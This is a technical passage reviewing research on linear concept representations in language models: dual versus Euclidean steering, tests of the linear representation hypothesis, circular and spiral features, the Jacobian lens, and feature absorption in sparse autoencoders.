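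### Tests on Gemma and MetaCLIP

Park and colleagues tested both methods in the last layer of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model. They collected over 300 word pairs and studied four contrasts: from a verb's base form to its third-person, "-ing" and past forms, and from English to French. The texts came from the first 256 tokens of 10,000 web passages. They kept only positions where the three most likely words belonged to one side of a contrast and had a combined probability of at least 0.7. They then steered until the target side's probability reached 0.9999.

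In practice they take many small steps. A step Δ in the text vector moves φ by approximately Cov[γ | λ]Δ, where Cov[γ | λ] is the covariance of the word vectors weighted by their current probabilities. Each step therefore requires solving

$$\mathrm{Cov}[\gamma\mid\lambda]\,\Delta = \varepsilon\,\beta_W$$

This often has no solution. If the model gives probability only to "father" and "uncle", the covariance contains no variation in the direction of "mother". Park and colleagues fix this by adding 0.005 times the identity matrix to the covariance, which first spreads the probability over more words. But the identity matrix gives the model's original coordinates a special role, so the practical method again depends somewhat on the coordinates, a drawback missing from the theory.

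In one example, steering was meant to change the word following "Author gives an insight into what it costs US taxpayers to build and" from a base verb to a third-person verb. Euclidean steering gave much of the probability to "to" along the way, while dual steering moved it from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". In MetaCLIP-2, Euclidean steering of "a photo of one cat" from cat to dog temporarily made an image of both animals the best match. Dual steering shifted the match from the image of a cat to the image of a dog, and from the cat with a bicycle to the dog with a bicycle.

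The researchers measured the total probability of the paired words, the divergence between the off-target distributions before and after steering, and changes in the ranking of off-target words. Dual steering generally did better on all three measures in both models. They plot the results as curves and don't summarise the size of the advantage.

Part of the advantage comes from the choice of vector. The main comparison uses the difference between two groups' average dual coordinates, but this is a word-side vector, which is the wrong kind to add to λ. Park and colleagues also tried the difference between the groups' average text vectors. With this vector, Euclidean steering kept the probability of the paired words steady for several contrasts and changed the off-target distribution only slightly, although the ranking of off-target words could still shift considerably. However, they say that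 Euclidean steering works best when nearly all the probability is on paired words, and their selection of texts favoured such cases.

The assumption about the probe also failed. At the same probe score, dual-steered text vectors typically gave the target concept a lower probability than the vectors of natural texts did. So a probe that separates natural texts well can still be wrong about vectors that no natural text produces.

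Wang and colleagues measured the advantage in intermediate layers, where most steering takes place. They computed how a change in those layers affects the final prediction, and chose the step that changes the prediction least for a given change in the concept. As a control, they ran the same procedure with the Euclidean metric. They compared the two versions at equal concept probabilities for three verb contrasts.

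| Model | Layers | Median ratio of off-target divergence, Euclidean to corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3 to 11 | 1.30 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 and 16 | 1.79 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 and 18 | 2.45 |

The difference was no longer significant at about three-quarters of the depth of the two larger models. The ratios leave out cases where either method failed to reach the target. Kerce (2026), in *Stream separation improves Bregman conditioning in transformers*, measured the covariance from the softmax at intermediate layers of standard transformers and found that it had an effective rank of only 8 in 516 dimensions. Small errors can greatly change the inverse of such a matrix, so the last-layer recipe can't be used unchanged at earlier layers.

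### Whitening as the case where every word is equally likely

The covariance in the dual step also measures how much a small step Δ changes the prediction:

$$D(P_\lambda\|P_{\lambda+\Delta}) \approx \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}[\gamma\mid\lambda]\,\Delta$$

The covariance Cov[γ | λ] is the **local metric**, an inner product that varies from text to text. The first step of dual steering is proportional to Cov[γ | λ]⁻¹β_W. The causal inner product that Park and colleagues introduced in 2023 gives a steering vector of the same form, Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_W. However, Cov(γ) weights every word in the vocabulary equally, while the local metric weights each word by its probability.

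The two covariances are equal at λ = 0, because every word is equally likely there. The KL divergence caused by a small step from λ = 0 is therefore approximately half the step's squared whitened length. This gives some meaning to whitening's choice of equal variances, for which the 2023 paper had no principle. But after a real text, a few words are far more likely than the rest, so this justifies whitening only at a point far from where models operate.

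Whether whitening still gives the right direction elsewhere depends on the model's predictions. In the earlier model with "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine", sex and language are independent for every text, so the dual step for sex always points along (1, −1), the direction whitening gives, and only its length varies. In the model with "friend", whitening gives (1, 0), the direction of the probe itself, so it wouldn't have prevented the leak. At the starting text, the dual step points along (1, −0.96), 44° away. Whitening assumes that the concepts are independent across the vocabulary, but to give the right direction, it also needs them to be independent in the model's current prediction.

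### What a fixed concept vector still guarantees

Suppose "animal" has an exact concept vector of length b, as defined by Park and colleagues in 2025. By the magnitude theorem, adding α times this vector raises the logit of every animal word by αb² and leaves the other logits unchanged. For any text and any α, the ratios between the probabilities of animal words therefore stay the same, as do the ratios between the probabilities of all other words.

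It is also the smallest change that gives "animal" a particular final probability, since any other way of reaching that probability would add changes within one of the two groups, so dual steering can't improve on simple addition here. The dual steering theorem doesn't cover this case anyway, because the log-odds of "animal" aren't generally a linear function of the text vector, which means no exact probe exists.

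When animals become more likely, the probabilities of individual non-animals must fall. In the example with "friend", the exact vector for "female" is (1, −1), which has a dot product of 2 with "mother" and 0 with "father" and "friend". Adding it until "mother" and "father" are equally likely lowers the probability of "friend" from 0.265 to 0.155, although the odds of "friend" against "father" don't change. Keeping the probability of "friend" constant requires following the curved path, which isn't possible by adding a single vector.

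Adding a concept vector can also change the total probability of a separable concept, which should stay the same under the condition that *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* calls causal selectivity. Suppose that after some text, French words have 90% of the probability that goes to animals and 10% of the rest. Raising the probability of an animal from 10% to 50% then raises the probability of a French word from 18% to 50%, while the odds of "chien" against "dog" stay the same. The condition can therefore hold for odds within such pairs, but it holds for total probabilities only when the two concepts are independent in the current prediction.

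The effect of adding a vector of a given length also depends on how probable the concept's words already are. Multiplying the odds of an animal by 55, as in the earlier four-word example, raises its probability from 0.1% to 5%, from 10% to 86%, or from 99% to 99.98%. For a small multiple α, the divergence is about ½α²b⁴p(1 − p), where p is the current probability of an animal. For a category with 1,000 of Gemma-2B's 256,000 tokens, the same small step produces 64 times as much divergence at p = 0.5 as it does when all tokens are equally likely.

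Adding the vector at its full length would change the output too much. In the ideal case, that category's vector has a length of 16, so adding all of it would multiply the odds of the category's words by about e²⁵⁶ and make every other word practically impossible.

With an estimated vector, the proportions within each group may no longer stay the same. In the 2025 tests, a unit step for plant⇒animal typically changed the odds between an individual mammal and reptile by a factor of more than three, and doubling the step would square that factor. The balance between mammals and reptiles held only on average over all word pairs. If "dog" and "lizard" are the only likely words in a given text, the result depends on the error for that pair. Dual steering can reduce such errors because it adjusts to the words that are currently likely, but it can't correct a probe that measures the wrong thing,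 such as the topic of the passage instead of the next word.

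## What the evidence means for the linear representation hypothesis

Whether the last-layer results support the linear representation hypothesis depends on the version of the hypothesis. Lee and colleagues distinguish three in their survey. The first two come from a 2024 essay by Lewis Smith: the **strong version**, in which networks represent every feature they use as a linear direction, and the **weak version**, in which they represent some features this way. The **causal version** consists of Park and colleagues' 2023 definitions, under which the word pairs for a concept share a direction, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it.

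The last-layer experiments support the weak version of the hypothesis, but that version requires only one feature to have a direction. The French⇒Spanish direction, which separated Wikipedia passages in the two languages, would be enough.

These results give little support to the strong version of the hypothesis. Researchers chose the concepts themselves, mostly from analogy lists and WordNet, so a high success rate on them may not carry over to the features that a network uses. Linear representations also failed for some relations. In LLaMA-2, pairs of things and their parts did not share a common direction, and OLMo-7B could name a star's constellation far more reliably than a linear map could change the model's answer.

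The causal version of the hypothesis holds approximately in the last layer for contrasts such as male⇒female. It partly fails for categories, because a single vector can steer towards "animal" even though no exact linear probe for "animal" exists.

### A version that can fail

Lee and colleagues point out that no counterexample can refute the weak version, because its defenders can always reply that the feature in question wasn't one of the "some". Success with one model also doesn't guarantee success with the next, which may have a different design and different training data. They propose that every claim should name a model, a layer, a feature and a set of data. Let h(x) be the model's internal vector for input x at the chosen layer, and f(x) the correct value of the feature. The model represents the feature linearly if some matrix W and vector b satisfy

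$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\text{loss}\big(W h(x) + b,\; f(x)\big)\Big] \le \varepsilon$$

where D is the distribution of the data and ε is the error one is willing to accept.

An early experiment described in the survey shows why the choice of feature matters. Researchers trained a small GPT model on records of the board game Othello and looked for the state of the board in the model's internal vectors. Linear probes for whether a disc was black or white were right 62–75% of the time. Probes for whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99% accuracy in the fourth layer. A disc is black if it belongs to the player about to move and that player is Black, or if neither is true. A linear probe can't compute this either-or from those two facts, so a researcher who probes for colour could conclude that the model represents the board non-linearly.

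The formula covers only whether one can read a feature from the internal vectors. Lee and colleagues treat the model's use of the feature as a separate claim, which requires showing that changing the internal vector changes the output in the corresponding way. A probe can succeed on information that the later layers do not use.

Most of the last-layer evidence concerns use, such as the effects of plant⇒animal that Park and colleagues calculated without any text. These calculations don't show that texts whose next word should be an animal differ from other texts along the "animal" vector. The Wikipedia test found such a difference between French and Spanish texts, but the WordNet tests used only word vectors.

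As in the WordNet tests, the condition is informative only if W and b also work for inputs the researchers didn't use to find them.

### Days of the week on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for features that need more than one dimension. They call a multidimensional feature **irreducible** if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into independent parts, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together. A representation that gives each breed of dog its own corner of a simplex is reducible, because a dog has only one breed. The simplices that Park and colleagues describe for categories therefore aren't evidence against the idea that features are one-dimensional.

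Engels and colleagues looked for candidates using sparse autoencoders for layers inside GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped dictionary vectors that point in similar directions and plotted what each group contributes to the internal vectors. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. Mistral had circles for days and months.

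They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months, and Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10 right even though it has the circles, which illustrates that a model can't necessarily use the information that can be read from it.

In Mistral and Llama, the researchers moved the internal vector for the day in the question to another day's place on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector. They also moved the vector to points in the plane that no day occupies and found that Mistral's answer depended on the angle around the circle.

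The main experiments found the circle with a linear probe trained on the five leading directions of variation. With seven days and five dimensions, such a probe could probably fit an approximate circle to almost any order of the days. The circles from the autoencoders are better evidence because nobody specified an order in advance. For days of the week in Mistral, interventions in the autoencoder's plane worked nearly as well as interventions in the probe's plane at the same layer. Two layers earlier, interventions in the autoencoder's plane still worked, but those in the probe's plane had almost no effect.

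Days of the week arranged on a circle are a counterexample to the claim that every feature is one-dimensional. They are still consistent with the claim that the representation is linear, as Engels and colleagues point out, because the circle lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace. A linear map can also identify each day perfectly from its two coordinates, because each of the seven points is the furthest one in its own direction. But a linear map can't recover the day's number. If Monday is 0 and Sunday is 6, the best linear estimate from an evenly spaced circle is 2 for Monday and 4 for Sunday, and it captures only two-thirds of the variance. Under the survey's definition, whether the days are linearly represented therefore depends on whether the feature is specified as the day's identity or its number.

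However, a flat circle can't be the whole representation in the last layer. If the seven word vectors formed a regular heptagon in a plane, the two most likely days would always be neighbors on the heptagon, so no text could make Monday and Thursday the top two. A simplex with seven corners would allow this, and a regular one can be projected onto a plane as a heptagon. The days could therefore form a circle in the plane that a model uses for counting and a simplex in the full space.

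### Numbers on a spiral

Lee and colleagues cite studies that found other non-linear shapes. One study found that GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and LLaMA-3-8B represent the numbers in two-digit addition as a spiral, and another found a spiral for the periodic table in LLaMA-3-70B.

If a spiral rises at a constant rate, like a spiral staircase, it combines a circle with a straight line. Suppose a model stores the number n at

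$$\big(\cos(2\pi n/10),\; \sin(2\pi n/10),\; n/10\big)$$

The third coordinate gives the size of the number, so a one-dimensional probe can read it. The first two give its last digit, so 17, 27 and 37 lie directly above one another. If the feature is the size or the last digit, this spiral, like the circle, refutes only the claim that features are one-dimensional. A model with only these three coordinates would represent evenness non-linearly, because even and odd digits alternate around the circle and no plane separates them along the whole spiral. A real model could store evenness in another dimension.

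Concentric rings are a more serious counterexample to linearity. The survey cites a study which found that gated recurrent units, an older type of network, represent a token's position in a sequence this way. If position 1 occupies a circle of radius 1 and position 2 a circle of radius 2 around the same centre, no straight line separates them, and adding a fixed vector can't move every point from one ring to the other. This counts against the strong version of the hypothesis for neural networks in general, but it isn't evidence that transformers use such rings.

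### Which property belongs to which object

A sum of concept vectors has a different problem. "A red cube and a blue ball" and "a blue cube and a red ball" contain the same four concepts, so adding up the vectors for red, blue, cube and ball gives the same result for both. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, argue that models avoid this by binding each **filler**, such as a colour or a word, to a **role**, such as an object or a grammatical position. In their account, the internal vector is a linear transformation of

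$$\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i$$

where fᵢ is the vector of a filler, rᵢ is the vector of its role, and ⊗ multiplies every coordinate of one by every coordinate of the other.

Let red be (1, 0) and blue (0, 1), and let the cube and the ball have the role vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). The two descriptions then give different matrices:

$$\text{red cube, blue ball: } \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{blue cube, red ball: } \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

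Multiplying either matrix by the cube's role vector returns the cube's colour. This is a linear operation on the four numbers, so a linear probe can recover the colour.

Binding therefore refutes the idea that a representation is a sum of vectors for separate concepts, with nothing to record how they belong together, but it doesn't refute linearity. Counting "red cube" as a separate concept would also save that idea, but it would require a vector for every combination, or 10,000 vectors for 100 properties and 100 objects. With fillers and roles, the model can build all of these combinations from only 200 vectors.

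Zhang and McCoy fitted their formula to sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. It explained over 60% of the variance in the vectors of three language models, including Qwen3-8B, and over 90% in three models designed to produce sentence vectors. They also used the formula to predict how the output would change if they replaced an internal vector with the corresponding vector from another sentence. The predicted and actual effects had a correlation above 0.999.

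The prediction test doesn't show that "actor" as subject and "actor" as object share any structure. The fitted model gave each of the 82 fillers 128 coordinates and each of the three roles four, so it could have assigned every combination an unrelated vector. A sum of separate concepts such as "actor as subject" could have fitted equally well. Testing combinations left out of the fitting is more informative, and Zhang and McCoy report that the model generalised to such combinations in an exploratory experiment.

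### Why the proofs stop at the last layer

The magnitude and hierarchy theorems rely on the log-odds formula, which holds only for the last layer's vectors. An earlier layer's vector first passes through the remaining layers, which aren't linear. Suppose one of those layers contains a unit that outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. Adding 1 to an input of 2 raises the output by 1, but adding 1 to an input of −2 changes nothing. Adding the same vector can therefore have different effects after different texts, but the proofs require the effect to be the same after every text.

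Lee and colleagues also stress this limit, but they suggest that one can unify probing and steering in any layer. If one adds αv to an internal vector h and measures the result with v, the reading rises by α‖v‖². This holds for every nonzero v, including a random one, so it shows only that the probe's reading changes. The effect on the model's output still depends on the later layers. The argument also uses the same vector as a probe and as a displacement, which again assumes the Euclidean inner product.

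### Word vectors for earlier layers

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published a way to connect earlier layers to output words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the **Jacobian lens**. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how small changes in one vector affect another. For each layer, the researchers calculated how small changes in the internal vector affect the final-layer vectors at the same position and all later ones, and averaged the results over a thousand prompts. If J is this average, then apart from a normalisation step, the score of a word y is

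$$\gamma(y)^\top J h = \big(J^\top\gamma(y)\big)^\top h$$

so Jᵀγ(y) acts as a word vector for the earlier layer. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and compares internal vectors directly with the last layer's word vectors.

The Jacobian lens extends part of the last-layer geometry to earlier layers, but only in an average sense. Since Jᵀ is a linear map, word pairs with parallel steps in the last layer also have parallel steps in every earlier layer. If J is invertible, whitening the new word vectors gives the same lengths and angles as whitening the original ones. Repeating the WordNet tests on these vectors would therefore reproduce the last-layer results and wouldn't be independent evidence about the earlier layer. Getting such evidence would require testing whether the internal vectors of real texts, and the effects of changing them, fit the same geometry.

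In roughly the first third of a model, the readings are noisy. In the middle layers, they are often words for concepts that are not in the input or about to appear in the output. When asked to count to five and introspect, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote only the count, but the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "thoughts". In the final few layers, the readings switched to the next output word.

*J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, summarises the paper's interventions. When the model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the model changed the answer from 8 to 6. The researchers also replaced Spanish with French inside the model while it processed a Spanish passage. When asked for an author who wrote in that language, the model named Victor Hugo, but it continued the passage in Spanish. A claim that a model uses a feature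 should therefore specify the task. Replacing France with China produced the appropriate answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the intervention, so the control is far from exact.

The lens also leaves out much of what the middle layers contain. It covers only concepts with single-token names. According to *J-Space*, about 25 of the lens's vectors are typically active at once, and they explain at most about 10% of the variance beyond what random directions would. Even a perfect theory of word vectors might therefore describe only a small part of the middle layers.

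### Hierarchies in the middle layers

Sakata and colleagues studied hierarchies directly in the middle layers, using names of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. Their linear maps from names to categories are also average Jacobians, but each map covers a single relation and goes from a middle layer to a later layer. They estimated a separate map from eight examples for each domain and level of the hierarchy, then inverted it to get a direction for each category.

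In Llama 3.1 8B, these directions identified the right category for 93% of organisations but only 52% of research topics. Linear support vector machines, a standard kind of classifier, reached 72% for organisations and 36% for research topics, even though their training data included part of the test data.

The following table compares all four models on organisms, using only examples that all of them answered correctly without intervention. As before, each intervention replaces the direction for the correct category with the direction for another.

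| Model | Layers used for name and category | Total layers | Right category | Successful interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12 and 15 | 28 | 90% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 and 21 | 32 | 75% | 53% |
| Qwen3 8B | 20 and 27 | 36 | 81% | 35% |
| Qwen3 14B | 25 and 28 | 40 | 80% | 12% |

The category was about as readable in Qwen3 14B as in the other models, but the interventions rarely worked. Sakata and colleagues suggest that this model may not linearly encode the information that influences its predictions. Interventions also succeeded much less often when the researchers applied a map from one domain to another, although the directions often still identified the right category.

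These results support the weak version in the middle layers of four models. They don't show where a model uses the hierarchy, because the researchers changed the vectors in every layer at once. The maps for each level are also separate and can disagree. In one case, they placed dolphins among the cetaceans at one level and among the fish at the next, which a properly nested representation would not allow.

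### Why middle layers often work better

The theory is strongest for the last layer, but Lee and colleagues report that probing and steering usually work best in the middle of a network. For sentiment, both peak there and decline in later layers. A study of traits such as truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) found the best results in layer 15 of a 28-layer model. Several of the non-linear shapes, including the number spirals, appear in last layers.

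The survey cites a 2025 study by Skean and colleagues that uses information theory, geometry and stability to explain why middle layers often provide better representations. Lee and colleagues consider it an open problem why those layers should also be more *linear*. The explanations based on training don't answer this question either, because the proofs about gradient descent, too, are about the last layer.

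Part of the mismatch probably arises because the two lines of research study different concepts. In the theory, a concept is a property of the next word. A sentiment probe measures a property of the whole review, and little of that information is needed in the last layer to predict a next word like "the". The Jacobian lens readings fit this explanation, since they shift from general concepts to the next word in the final layers. The theorems don't predict that the last layer represents the topic or tone of a passage well.

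The effect of steering also depends on the layer. A vector added in the last layer changes only the prediction at that position. A vector added in a middle layer passes through the remaining layers, which can combine it with other information and carry it to later positions. Steering in a middle layer can therefore affect a longer answer more, even if the concept is equally linear in both layers.

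Not every feature declines towards the end, however. The accuracy of linear probes for places and dates rises until about halfway through the network and then levels off. Comparisons between studies also mix different models, features and datasets, so they can't isolate the effect of depth. A clearer test would use the same model, features and datasets in every layer, and measure both reading and steering for a property of the next word and a property of the whole passage. If the explanation above is right, the next-word property should remain strong in the last layer while the passage property declines.

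## What sparse autoencoder features show when concepts are nested

In the experiments so far, researchers chose a concept, such as "animal" or "French", and looked for its vector. With sparse autoencoders (SAEs), training first produces a dictionary of latents, and researchers then work out which concept, if any, each latent represents. Nested concepts are a problem for SAEs because training rewards describing a text with as little latent activity as possible, and "mammal" already implies "animal".

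### How an SAE rebuilds a vector

An SAE is a small network with two parts. The encoder takes an internal vector h and gives each latent an activation, which is zero or a positive number. The decoder multiplies each latent's decoder vector by its activation and adds up the results:

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}) \qquad\qquad \hat h = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

The rows of W_enc are the encoder vectors, the columns of W_dec are the decoder vectors, and the function σ sets most activations to zero. There are usually many more latents than coordinates, so many combinations of latents would rebuild h equally well. Training chooses among them by minimising

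$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \alpha\sum_i z_i$$

The first term is the error in the rebuilt vector. The second is the sparsity penalty, a constant α times the sum of the activations. In this classic design, σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A TopK SAE instead keeps the k largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent and sets activations below it to zero.

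If we made every decoder vector ten times as long and every activation a tenth as large, the penalty would fall by 90% but the rebuilt vector would stay the same. Standard training prevents this by fixing the length of every decoder vector at 1, as Paulo and Belrose (2025) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*.

### Three magnitudes

Because of this convention, three quantities that people might call the "strength" of a concept are largely unrelated. In the earlier four-word example, the concept vector for "mammal" is (2, 2, 0), while an SAE latent pointing the same way has the decoder vector (0.71, 0.71, 0).

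| Magnitude | What determines it | Value for "mammal" |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the concept vector | The stored word vectors and the inner product | 2.83, whatever the text |
| Activation of the latent | The text and the encoder | 2.83 for a text at (2, 2, 0), 1.41 for a text at (1, 1, 0) |
| Norm of the decoder vector | Convention | 1 |

The activation for the text at (2, 2, 0) equals the concept vector's length only because that text's vector happens to equal the concept vector. A decoder vector can match a concept's direction, but its norm doesn't indicate the concept's length. SAE dictionaries therefore provide no evidence for or against the claim that concepts such as "animal" have a definite length.

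### Animal plus an offset

Park and colleagues suggest in the 2025 paper that researchers are using SAEs to look for the wrong vectors. Researchers hope to find separate latents for animal, mammal and bird, but according to the paper these representations are "strongly co-linear" and so may be hard to disentangle. A latent for animal and one for each offset (mammal minus animal, bird minus animal) would be "cleanly separated" and just as easy to interpret. Park and colleagues don't train an SAE to test this.

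In the four-word example, the suggestion works for parent and child. The animal vector, (2, 0, 0), is at 45° to the mammal vector and at 90° to the mammal offset, (0, 2, 0). The suggestion works less well for siblings, because the mammal and bird vectors are already perpendicular, while their offsets point in opposite directions. With more siblings, the offsets get closer to perpendicular, but so do the parent and child vectors. If animals divided into ten equally large kinds, the exact theory would give a cosine of about −0.11 between two offsets and 0.32 between a parent and its child. The vectors that Park and colleagues estimated from Gemma overlap more than the exact theory predicts, so the measurements give their worry about overlap some support.

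Overlap doesn't by itself prevent an SAE from telling concepts apart. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish a feature's representation vector, which the feature adds to the internal vector, from its probe vector, which is used to read the feature. In an SAE, these correspond to the decoder and encoder vectors. Reading several features at once requires each probe vector to be nearly perpendicular to the *other* features' representation vectors, but the representation vectors can overlap one another. For example, the decoder vectors (1, 0, 0) for animal and (0.71, 0.71, 0) for mammal are 45° apart. The encoder vectors (1, −1, 0) and (0, 1.41, 0) separate them because each has a dot product of 1 with its own decoder vector and 0 with the other.

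This animal encoder outputs 2 − 2 = 0 for a text at (2, 2, 0), even though "dog" and "cat" are by far the most likely next words. The output is zero because the mammal latent already accounts for the whole vector.

### Why the penalty silences "animal"

The sparsity penalty pushes training towards this outcome. To rebuild (2, 2, 0), an SAE with latents for animal and the offset needs an activation of 2 for each, a total of 4, while an SAE with a mammal latent needs a single activation of 2.83. Both rebuild the vector perfectly, but the penalty is smaller with the mammal latent. Training a TopK SAE also favours the mammal latent, because it takes up one of the k places and the other solution takes up two.

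Using one latent instead of several reduces the sparsity penalty more with each level of the hierarchy. For example, a text at (2, 2, 1) favours "dog" over "cat". One latent pointing in that direction has a penalty of 3, while separate latents for the three perpendicular steps have a total penalty of 5.

Merging works well for nested concepts because the child never occurs without the parent, so a mammal latent can include the animal vector and be correct whenever it is active. If an SAE merged "animal" with "French" in the same way, it would need more latents for animals in English, French words that aren't animals, and so on, which quickly becomes impractical with a limited dictionary.

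How completely the "animal" latent can turn off depends on the encoder. The vector for texts that leave the kind of animal open, (2, 0, 0), lies halfway between (2, 2, 0) for mammals and (2, −2, 0) for birds. Before the ReLU, a latent's value at the halfway point is the average of its values at the two ends. A latent that is inactive on mammal and bird texts must therefore also be inactive on texts that leave the kind open. A ReLU SAE could instead drop the "animal" latent and reconstruct those texts' vector from the mammal and bird latents, with activations of 1.41 each. This gives a lower total sparsity penalty than using "animal" and offsets if fewer than about 59% of the animal texts leave the kind open.

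TopK SAEs don't have this restriction, because a latent's activation also depends on how the other latents respond. Suppose k is 1, so that only the latent with the largest response activates, and each encoder vector equals its decoder vector. On a text about a mammal, the "mammal" latent activates because its response is 2.83 and the "animal" latent's is 2. On a text that doesn't specify the kind of animal, the "animal" latent activates because its response is 2 and the "mammal" latent's is 1.41. The "animal" latent would look perfectly interpretable to anyone who read only the texts that activate it, but it wouldn't activate on texts about dogs.

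### Absorption and splitting in trained SAEs

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found this effect in practice in *A is for Absorption* and named it **feature absorption**. A latent that seems to represent a general concept fails to activate in some cases where it should, and a latent for something more specific supplies the missing direction.

They first produced absorption in a toy model with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When feature 1 could occur only together with feature 0, the latent for feature 0 stopped activating whenever feature 1 was present, and the decoder vector for feature 1 became a mixture of both features. Absorption can also be partial. When the strength of feature 0 varied slightly, its latent still activated when feature 1 was present, but at about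 0.2 instead of 1.

They also prove that absorption lowers the penalty. Let f₁ and f₂ be perpendicular vectors of length 1 for a parent and its child, and let δ measure the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The two latents have these weights:

| | Encoder | Decoder | Activation on f₁ + f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent latent | f₁ − δf₂ | f₁ | 1 − δ |
| Child latent | f₂ | f₂ + δf₁ | 1 |

For every δ, the SAE rebuilds both f₁ and f₁ + f₂ exactly, but the total activation on f₁ + f₂ falls from 2 to 1 as δ rises. In this proof, the child's decoder vector can grow to a length of 1.41. Fixing its length at 1 weakens the incentive to absorb but doesn't remove it, because the child's activation then has to rise to √(1 + δ²) and the total still falls from 2 to 1.41. The four-word example has the same saving at twice the scale, from 4 to 2.83.

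Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in language models using a spelling task, where the right answer is always known. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts asking for the first letter of a word and examined hundreds of published SAEs for its layers. One SAE in layer 3 had a latent that seemed to represent "starts with S". It responded to most such words but not to "short", which activated a latent for the word "short" instead. The "short" latent's decoder vector had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But its activation was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction.

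Switching off the "short" latent strongly reduced the model's preference for the letter S. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's decoder vector, switching the latent off no longer had a significant effect. The model therefore used the absorbed component to spell the word. Switching off only the main latent would not have fully removed "starts with S" from the model, because the "short" latent also carried it.

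Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including those they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in SAEs with fewer active latents per input. The measure is conservative because it counts a case only if none of the main latents are active, a linear probe still detects the letter, and a single other latent has by far the largest effect on the answer.

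These experiments concern words nested in spelling classes. The same incentive applies to dogs nested among mammals, but the experiments don't measure how often a latent for "animal" misses dogs. One could measure this with the same method, by training a probe for "animal" and listing the animals that the probe detects and the latent misses.

**Feature splitting** is related to absorption but less harmful. In a larger dictionary, specific latents such as "algebra" and "geometry" replace a general one such as "math". One SAE for Gemma-2-2B had separate latents for words starting with lower-case and upper-case L. Together they identify words that start with L without gaps. After absorption, the general latent remains but has gaps that its most active examples don't reveal. Chanin and colleagues detect splitting by training a classifier on one latent, then on two, and so on, and checking whether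 an added latent clearly improves it.

### Ordinary distances and earlier layers

The first of two differences between these results and the theory of concept vectors is the inner product. An SAE measures its error by ordinary Euclidean distance in the model's own coordinates. In those coordinates, Gemma's parent vectors were not at right angles to the differences between parent and child vectors. Park and colleagues tested this on word vectors, while a last-layer SAE reconstructs text vectors, but undoing the whitening generally removes the right angles for text vectors too.

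The angle between the animal vector and the mammal offset affects how much an SAE can reduce its sparsity penalty by merging them into one latent. Suppose both have length 2. Their sum has length 3.46 if they are at 60° to each other, and length 2 if they are at 120°. With separate latents the penalty is 4 at either angle, so merging reduces it by 0.54 at 60° and by 2 at 120°. Two models that differ in this way can have identical outputs. Merging never increases the penalty, because the sum of two vectors is never longer than their combined lengths. The incentive to absorb therefore exists in any coordinates, but its strength varies with them.

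The other difference is that researchers train most SAEs on earlier layers, where the softmax theorems don't apply. The absorption measure stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then the model has copied the spelling information from the word to the position where it will answer, so changing the vector at the word has little effect. The measurements of absorption and the theory of nested concept vectors therefore cover different parts of the network. Liu and colleagues did train SAEs on the last layer of Pythia, but their test left out nested categories.

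### Whether latents do what their labels say

Since a dictionary has tens of thousands of latents, researchers usually have a language model write a label for each one from the texts that activate it. Wu, Arora and colleagues tested how accurate such labels are in *AXBENCH* (2025). They took 500 labels per task from published SAEs for two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and had GPT-4o mini write texts that express each concept. They also included difficult negative examples, which use a related word in a different sense.

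For detection, they reported the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than a text without it (the AUROC), where 0.5 is chance. For steering, they added a latent's decoder vector to the internal vectors while the model answered instructions. Another language model rated the answers from 0 to 2 for relevance, fluency and the presence of the concept.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
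|---|---|---|
| Difference between average vectors with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Asking a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Latent chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| Latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The low detection score for latents chosen by their labels is the most relevant result for anyone browsing an SAE dictionary. The concepts came from the SAEs' own labels, which should have favoured the SAEs. Much of the fault probably lies with the labels rather than the dictionaries, because the score rose to 0.917 when Wu and colleagues used up to 144 labelled examples to search for the best latent. They acknowledge that automatic labels tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts.

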